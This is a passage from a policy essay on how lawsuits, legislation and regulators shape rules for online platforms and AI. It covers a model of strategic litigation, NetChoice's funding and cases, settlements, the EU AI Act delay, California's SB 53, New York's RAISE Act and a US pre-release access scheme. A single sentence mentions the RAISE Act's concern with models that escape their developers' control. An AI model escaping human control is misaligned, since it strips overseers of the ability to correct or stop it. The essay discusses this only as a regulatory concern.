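Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model that influence mathematically in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*. In their model, a high court has a fixed view of who should win. Lower courts see only the results of its past cases, and in the simplest version they decide each new dispute the same way as the most similar precedent. A strategic litigator chooses which cases to bring to the high court.

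Suppose we score a platform's conduct from 0 (very careful) to 1 (reckless), and the high court would hold platforms liable above 0.5. It has decided two cases so far, finding no liability at 0.2 and liability at 0.8. Lower courts therefore draw the line halfway between the two, at 0.5, which happens to match the high court's view.

| | Highest score with no liability | Lowest score with liability | Lower courts' boundary |
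|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A company wins a case at 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.645 |
| An opponent wins a case at 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When the company wins at 0.49, the high court's own standard stays the same. But a platform that scores 0.6 is now closer to the company that won than to the one that lost at 0.8, so lower courts will rule in its favor. If disputes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, lower courts now decide 14.5 percent of them wrongly. The company cannot push the boundary much further, because even a win at 0.499 would leave it just under 0.65.

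An opponent can put the boundary back at 0.5 by bringing a case at 0.51. The opponent could also have exploited the same gap by bringing that case before the company brought its own, which would have put the boundary at 0.355. The paper does not model this contest because it assumes there is only one strategic litigator.

Money matters most in the contest. The opponent needs a client with the right facts and enough money to reach the high court, and the company can try to pay that client to settle first. Suppose the company expects 1,000 more claims of $100,000 each, spread evenly along the scale. The difference between 0.5 and 0.645 is then worth $14.5 million to the company, so it could offer the client $1 million to settle a $100,000 claim, which few people would refuse.

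Dutz and colleagues also show that a litigator can gain by losing. For example, a platform association might want platforms to be free of liability in every kind of dispute except the impersonation of businesses, where its own members are the victims. The high court would hold platforms liable in every kind of dispute except impersonation, but it has not yet ruled, and lower courts find for plaintiffs by default. The association backs a business that sues over impersonation and loses in the high court. Lower courts have only that precedent to follow, so they start rejecting all the other claims too. This gives the association nearly everything it wanted.

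Planning a series of cases also helps litigants get the rules they want. In some of the paper's examples, a litigator who always brings the single most useful case never reaches a goal it could have reached. In others, the first case has to move the law in the wrong direction before later cases can move it back. Only a litigant who can pay for a series of cases can follow such a plan.

The high court's views still limit which rules a litigator can get. In a second version of the model, each case has several relevant facts and lower courts learn how to weigh them. The litigator cannot get a rule that weighs the facts in broadly the opposite way to the high court. But if a rule is achievable and the litigator can bring any case it likes, two well-chosen cases are enough to get it.

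The paper calls its model "highly stylized" and warns that it may have no bearing on real American courts. It assumes that the litigator knows how the high court would decide every case, and that the high court gives no reasons. The second assumption probably matters more, because a real high court deciding a case at 0.49 would usually explain that the company had come close to the line, and a lower court would then hesitate to excuse a platform at 0.6. Real litigants also make mistakes, as Google did when it took its dispute with Spain's data protection authority to court and helped create the right to delisting.

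### Who pays for the lawsuits

NetChoice is the clearest example of a repeat player in internet law. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* lists Alphabet, Meta and X among NetChoice's members. The group counted six ongoing lawsuits as a plaintiff in 2023 and 17 by mid-2025. When Foster (2026) announced another suit in November in *NetChoice Sues New York*, the group's website listed 27 past and present cases of its own in 18 states.

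NetChoice's income has grown with its caseload, though not steadily. ProPublica's *Netchoice* shows revenue of $3.2 million in 2020, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023. NetChoice spent $16.4 million on outside lobbyists in 2022, according to Siviq, a website that displays non-profits' tax returns, so the peak that year was not mainly about lawsuits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), its partner in the *Moody* cases, gave it $518,750 that year for joint work on platform litigation, according to Cause IQ.

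NetChoice's 2024 return, also on Siviq, shows revenue of $22.6 million, $5.9 million in legal fees and $6.4 million in lobbying fees. It had 12 employees and paid three law firms more than $1 million each. If it had between six and 17 suits running that year, it spent an average of about $350,000 to $1 million per suit on outside lawyers.

Most families and many campaign groups could not afford that, but Meta takes in enough revenue in about 15 minutes to cover NetChoice's legal costs for the whole year. Those costs exclude what NetChoice's members spend on their own cases, such as the separate suits that Meta, TikTok and Google brought over California's feed laws. Companies seldom publish those figures.

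Most civil society litigators depend on donations and grants. The Center for Humane Technology and EPIC ask for money on the web pages that describe their court work. But some groups are large. The American Civil Liberties Union, which won *Reno*, raises hundreds of millions of dollars a year and has brought test cases for a century.

Indian groups also need permission from the Ministry of Home Affairs to accept foreign donations, and the same ministry runs Sahyog, the takedown portal that some of them oppose. A group that loses this permission can still sue, but it has to raise all its money in India.

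People without money can sometimes find someone to pay for their case in return for a share of the proceeds. American lawyers often take injury cases on contingency, earning a percentage if they win and nothing if they lose. Outside investors called litigation funders do something similar for larger claims, and have backed collective actions against technology companies in the Netherlands. Indian advocates are not allowed to charge contingency fees, though many take public interest cases for free.

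Both arrangements depend on a large award of damages, so they work for a family suing OpenAI or for authors suing Anthropic over nearly half a million books. They don't help a comedian who wants a court to strike down a censorship rule, because winning would not bring in any money to share.

### Rich litigants who lost

Well-funded technology companies have failed to win many of the cases that mattered most to them. X lost to the Indian government over Sahyog. Zalando and Amazon lost their first challenges to the Digital Services Act. xAI failed to persuade trial judges in California and Minnesota, although an appeals court later suspended the Minnesota law.

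Shreya Singhal, a law student, helped get Section 66A struck down. Mario Costeja González won a right against Google that everyone in the EU can now use, and a small Dutch group made Meta redesign its feeds.

X's size did not help it in India, where Kunal Kamra, as a citizen, could make a free speech argument that the company could not. In general, the individuals and small groups did best when a constitution, a charter or a clear statutory duty gave them a strong claim and the case needed little expensive evidence. Showing what a chatbot did to someone's mind costs a plaintiff much more.

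Experience can even count against a litigant. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned much of NetChoice's injunction against California's design code for children's services. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) quotes the judges' observation that NetChoice, a party to many such cases, was "presumably aware of the expectations for a facial challenge". EPIC, which opposes NetChoice and had filed briefs in the case, unsurprisingly claims that the group's whole strategy has failed. But the court kept the block on the provisions about data protection and manipulative design because it found their wording too vague.

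CCIA lost more clearly in Texas, which passed a law requiring app stores to block minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, personally asked the governor to abandon it, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*. Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law* reports that CCIA sued and eventually asked the Supreme Court to block the law. In July 2026 the justices let Texas enforce it, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*.

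A case can also hurt a repeat player that stays out of it. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis complain that most internet companies avoided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* because they did not want to defend pornographic sites. The Supreme Court then upheld age checks for those sites, and Masnick and Gellis see the Sixth Circuit's ruling for Ohio a year later as part of the result.

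These examples show that wealth does not guarantee a win, but they come from famous cases, which people remember partly because the underdog won. A rich litigant who loses can usually try again. Zalando and Amazon have appealed, and NetChoice can revise its arguments and sue another state. A bereaved family has only one case, and if it loses at trial, it may not be able to afford an appeal.

### Governments as repeat players

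Galanter's best figures on choosing which cases to appeal come from the US government. In the 1960s the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, appealed only about a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than other appellants. It did unusually well when someone else appealed, winning 56 percent of those cases. Galanter cites research that credits this partly to the trust the office had earned from the justices by sending them few weak cases.

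The governments that regulate online content are in a similar position. India's central government takes part in every challenge to Sahyog, so it could ask the Supreme Court to combine them. The European Commission defends its decisions under the Digital Services Act whenever they are challenged, and could use what it learned from Zalando's lawsuit when defending itself against Amazon's. Neither has to worry that losing one case will use up its budget.

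Governments can also repeal or rewrite the rule in the middle of a case, which no private litigant can do, however rich it is.

American states are weaker repeat players than the federal government because each defends its own laws. Mississippi may have one lawsuit over age checks while NetChoice has many. State attorneys general have started to make up for this by working together. They support one another's appeals, as California did for Colorado over warning labels, and 47 states negotiated jointly with Meta. When states act together, the company may have less experience with the argument than they do.

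### Settling to avoid a precedent

Several of the largest technology cases ended without a ruling that binds other courts. Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia, TikTok and Snap settled before the first Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, and Anthropic settled with the authors in *Bartz*.

Companies settle for many reasons, not only to keep a court from ruling. Anthropic faced potential damages far above what it paid. The settlement also left in place Judge Alsup's ruling that training was fair use, which the authors might have overturned on appeal. Both sides gave up the chance of a more favorable precedent because further litigation could also have hurt their position.

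Settlement works less well when there are many plaintiffs. TikTok and Snap settled with one young woman, but thousands of similar claims remain, and Meta and YouTube have appealed the verdict in her case. If Meta and YouTube lose, the precedent could bind TikTok and Snap too. OpenAI would have to settle with twelve sets of plaintiffs in one California proceeding, and with eight states that want changes to its products as well as money.

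Lawyers also remember what their clients were paid. Galanter notes that settlements can work a little like precedents if the lawyers on one side share information, as American injury lawyers did. The Social Media Victims Law Center can use what it learned in Garcia's case when it negotiates for the next family. The firm is a repeat player even if each of its clients sues only once. But the public, legislators and parents do not learn what the firm knows.

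### Making the contest fairer

**Legal fees.** American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, but a federal statute lets people who successfully sue state officials over constitutional rights recover their fees. The Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that winning a preliminary injunction does not entitle plaintiffs to fees if the state then repeals the law. A small group can therefore get a bad law withdrawn and still have to pay all its own legal fees. Congress could amend the statute to cover such cases, but well-funded litigants such as NetChoice would also collect fees.

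In Europe the loser usually pays part of the winner's costs, which discourages poorer challengers. Frontex demanded more than €23,700 after winning a case over access to documents, and a bill like that would deter most people from suing. A cap on what non-profits and individuals owe when they lose a reasonable public interest case would help them without giving companies anything. Judges would have to decide which cases qualify, and that would sometimes be hard.

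A collective action turns many one-time litigants into something like a repeat player. Since 2023 an EU directive has required member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This is probably the most useful remedy for small losses spread over millions of people. But the lawyers and funders have their own interests and may accept a quick payment when a ruling would benefit the public more, so judges need to examine such settlements closely.

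**Third-party briefs.** Outsiders can file briefs in American appeals for much less than the cost of a lawsuit. Those who filed in *Moody* (Supreme Court, *No. 22-277*) included the law professor Eric Goldman and the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. But a party can also fund organisations that support it. In 2024 NetChoice gave $365,000 to TechFreedom, a think tank that often files briefs on internet law. That was a quarter of TechFreedom's revenue that year, which ProPublica's *Techfreedom* puts at $1.46 million.

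The grant was for general support, and TechFreedom may well have held the same views without it, but a judge reading both groups' arguments would want to know about the connection. Federal rules already require outsiders who file briefs to disclose whether a party paid for the brief itself. A draft amendment published in 2024 proposed also requiring disclosure when an outsider gets at least a quarter of its revenue from a party. NetChoice published comments from a coalition of associations that opposed the changes. Donors to unpopular causes can face retaliation if their names are disclosed, but that worry applies much less to a trade association's grants than to individuals' gifts.

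A government can pay for test cases, as Canada does through its Court Challenges Program. But this means paying people to sue it, so it may cut the funding, and Canadian governments have cancelled the programme twice. An independent fund given several years' money in advance would be harder to cut off. Regulators can also bring test cases, as Australia's consumer regulator did against Trivago, but they will not do so against their own government.

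Legislators could require companies that settle with families to publish any promise to change a product and any evidence of a continuing danger, while letting the amount and the names stay secret. Florida already refuses to enforce agreements that conceal a "public hazard". Disclosure would not create a precedent, but it would let other parents, regulators and legislators act on what one family's lawyers had found. A ban on settling would hurt the people it was meant to help, since many families want the money and their privacy more than a trial.

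## Is litigation really the main way AI rules get corrected?

Courts made about a third of the important changes to AI rules in India, the EU and the United States in 2025 and 2026. Legislatures made another third, and President Trump, ministries and regulators made the rest.

| Date | Place | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US | Trump revokes an order that made frontier developers share safety test results | Executive order |
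| February 2025 | EU | The Court of Justice requires understandable explanations of automated credit checks | Court ruling |
| June 2025 | US | A judge holds that training on purchased books is fair use | Court ruling |
| August 2025 | US | A judge rules against California's two election deepfake laws | Court ruling |
| September 2025 | US | California adopts SB 53, on catastrophic risks | Lobbying and legislation |
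| October 2025 | US | California adopts SB 243, on companion chatbots | Lobbying and legislation |
| November 2025 | EU | A Munich court holds that a model able to recite lyrics contains copies of them | Court ruling |
| December 2025 | US | New York adopts the RAISE Act, and Illinois later passes a similar law | Lobbying and legislation |
| February 2026 | India | New rules require labels on deepfakes and removal within three hours of an order | Ministry |
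| May 2026 | US | Colorado repeals and replaces its AI law | Lobbying and legislation |
| June 2026 | US | Trump creates a scheme for government access to models before release | Executive order |
| June 2026 | US | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Regulator |
| July 2026 | EU | The digital omnibus delays the AI Act's high-risk duties | Lobbying and legislation |
| August 2026 | EU | The Commission brings ChatGPT under the DSA's heaviest duties | Regulator |
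| October 2026 | US | An appeals court suspends Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Court ruling |

Three of the five rulings listed here applied older copyright or data protection law to AI. Only five of the fifteen entries changed or suspended a rule that officials had already written for AI: the revoked order on safety tests, California's deepfake laws, Colorado's law, the EU's high-risk duties and Minnesota's ban. Courts made the changes in California and Minnesota. Both concerned fake images or video, where challengers can argue free speech, and the Minnesota order is only temporary. A different list would give different totals.

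The causes of some corrections are disputable. Colorado was already rewriting its law when xAI sued, though the suit may have helped the new bill pass. Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243 after suing Character.AI, so the law could count partly as a result of litigation.

The threat of a lawsuit is not the main cause of any change in the table. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act shortly after Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws (Mintz, 2026). *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning. But threats may matter more than the table suggests, because a legislator who drops a clause on a lawyer's advice rarely announces it.

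### The EU delays its own law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in the digital omnibus, a package meant to give businesses more time and simplify overlapping rules. The Commission wanted the power to start the duties early if it decided that companies had the tools to comply, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final text has fixed dates instead, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope reports:

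- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products, such as medical devices.

The Council approved the text on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Another firm, Cooley, says it took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. That was six days before the old deadline. If the negotiations had overrun, the original duties would have applied, and regulators might have pursued companies for breaches that legislators later forgave.

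The whole process took about eight months, half as long as the EU's General Court takes for an average case. It also produced changes that no judge could have made. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus bans additional uses of AI, widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

Legislation has its own bias, though. Companies lobbied for the delay, while a job applicant who would have benefited from the original deadline has no realistic way to challenge it. The individual concern test blocks most direct lawsuits against the amendment, as it does against the AI Act itself.

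### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's law on catastrophic AI risks grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and let the state sue them if they did not. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) says he considered it too broad and not properly based on risk.

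Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill much narrower than SB 1047 in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, after what The New Republic describes as a years-long lobbying battle.

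SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not include SB 1047's liability for failing to prevent harm.

New York's bill became milder too. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The final RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). From January 2027, it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises an exemption that keeps these reports out of public records requests. The exemption makes it harder for outsiders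 to find evidence for a lawsuit.

In both states, politicians corrected the bills before anyone had to comply with them. That spared companies years of uncertainty, but no court tested their claims that stricter duties would be unworkable.

By late November 2026 nobody appeared to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In January the law firm Alston & Bird had expected challenges before long, and pointed out that SB 53 requires companies to disclose internal risk assessments, which goes beyond ordinary product disclosures. The Ninth Circuit's recent order on climate reporting suggests that the court might distrust such a requirement, because a risk assessment is partly a prediction. But each developer writes its own plan, and the think tank Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do, so a company would have trouble explaining why publishing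 its existing policy is a serious burden.

xAI's appeal over California's training-data law is a more immediate threat. Legal experts worry that a broad ruling could undermine transparency laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Congress could also override the state laws without any lawsuit. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

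### Government access before release

Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that, within hours of returning to office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on sharing safety tests. Less than a year and a half later, Trump's administration was deciding when the public could use particular models.

The change began with an executive order on 2 June 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three stages:

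1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public consultation.

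Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic episode made such requests hard to refuse. The Center generally opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

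The legal basis for the Anthropic letter is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use a model online receive its answers but not the model, so it is hard to argue that the company has exported it to them. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, although its ban covered foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework more plausible, but thinks that to justify such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

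The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Anthropic's models were back eight days later, so a judge may never decide whether the government acted lawfully. The rules for later models are also hard to challenge, because the administration finished its framework in August without publishing it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

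National security law limits what courts can do even when somebody sues. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the main federal statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A developer that needs approval for its next model also has a reason not to sue over the last one, although Anthropic did sue over its supply chain label.

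### Harms without a plaintiff

Lawsuits also do little for people who want stronger protection against a disaster that has not happened. Almost nobody has standing in an American federal court just because a future model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone could sue in time.

A developer can challenge a rule that is too strict by pointing to the cost of complying, but the people put at risk by a weak rule have no comparable injury to show. Lawsuits over these rules therefore mostly test whether they are too strict. People could sue a developer after a catastrophe, but the damages might exceed everything it owned.

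State governments can fill part of this gap. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI may produce evidence the state could not get otherwise. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all its incidents. The first page of the complaint does not cite SB 53, although that law was already in force. The state could also point to an attack on a real company, and its case would have been much weaker before that attack.

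Public interest litigation makes Indian courts more open to preventive suits. Vikas Vijay Nair could ask the Gujarat High Court for rules against deepfakes without having been the victim of one. But a judge who agrees that a danger exists still needs an agency with the staff to test models and enforce limits.

### How AI differs from online content

Courts may have more influence over AI than they had over online content, partly because it is still unclear whether AI companies have a safe harbour. Section 230 settled much of this question for American platforms in 1996, but no comparable law clearly covers a chatbot's own answers, so each injury suit can help set the basic rule. Indian law has a similar gap. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) explains that the IT Act sorts digital services into publishers and intermediaries, and that generative AI may not fit either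 category.

The second question is whether a chatbot's answers get the strong protection that *Reno* gave online speech in 1997. The same question arises for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system in case weights count as speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings already leave the federal government few ways to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

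AI changes quickly and can cause physical harm, and both are reasons to rely less on courts. Facebook posts have changed little since 2012, so the ruling in *Shreya Singhal* is still useful, but a ruling on today's chatbots may soon be out of date. Legislators have the same problem, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors transparency requirements over detailed technical rules.

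Most disputes over online content are about words and images, and a court can order a platform to restore a post it wrongly removed. New York's RAISE Act, however, is partly about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Checks on these dangers have to come before release, because a judgment cannot undo an epidemic caused by a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

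### The case for courts and the case for agencies

Jamison and Chelle (2026) argue in *America’s AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that American judges are becoming AI regulators without setting out to. They rely on the University of Florida student study that Chelle co-wrote. Their best argument is that Congress has not passed a general AI law, while people keep bringing disputes that judges have to decide. Rules that develop through real cases can also adapt as people learn what the technology does, whereas a detailed statute may lock in an early guess. They accept that this process is slow and expensive and leaves businesses with a patchwork of precedents.

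Some of their evidence supports their thesis only weakly. They say that *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, in which a hiring system screened out older applicants, shows that employers remain responsible for their software, but the case was settled without a ruling. They also write that states have enacted only a few AI bills, yet by October three states had laws on frontier models, not counting laws on other kinds of AI. Their description best fits copyright and personal injury, where disputes are mostly decided under existing law.

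Wilf-Townsend argues that courts should instead complement agencies and independent auditors, partly because lawsuits are slow. The main advantage of this approach is that an inspector can examine a model before it hurts anyone, without waiting for a plaintiff. This is much better for dealing with catastrophic risks. Specialists can also update a test when the models change.

But agencies need courts to check them. Auditors may go easy on the developers that pay them, and officials may favour one company over another. The government's secret framework for new models gives officials considerable power, because developers cannot read the rules or easily contest a decision. Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American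 Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Such a law would let the government stop a dangerous release quickly, but the developer could make it justify the decision to a judge.
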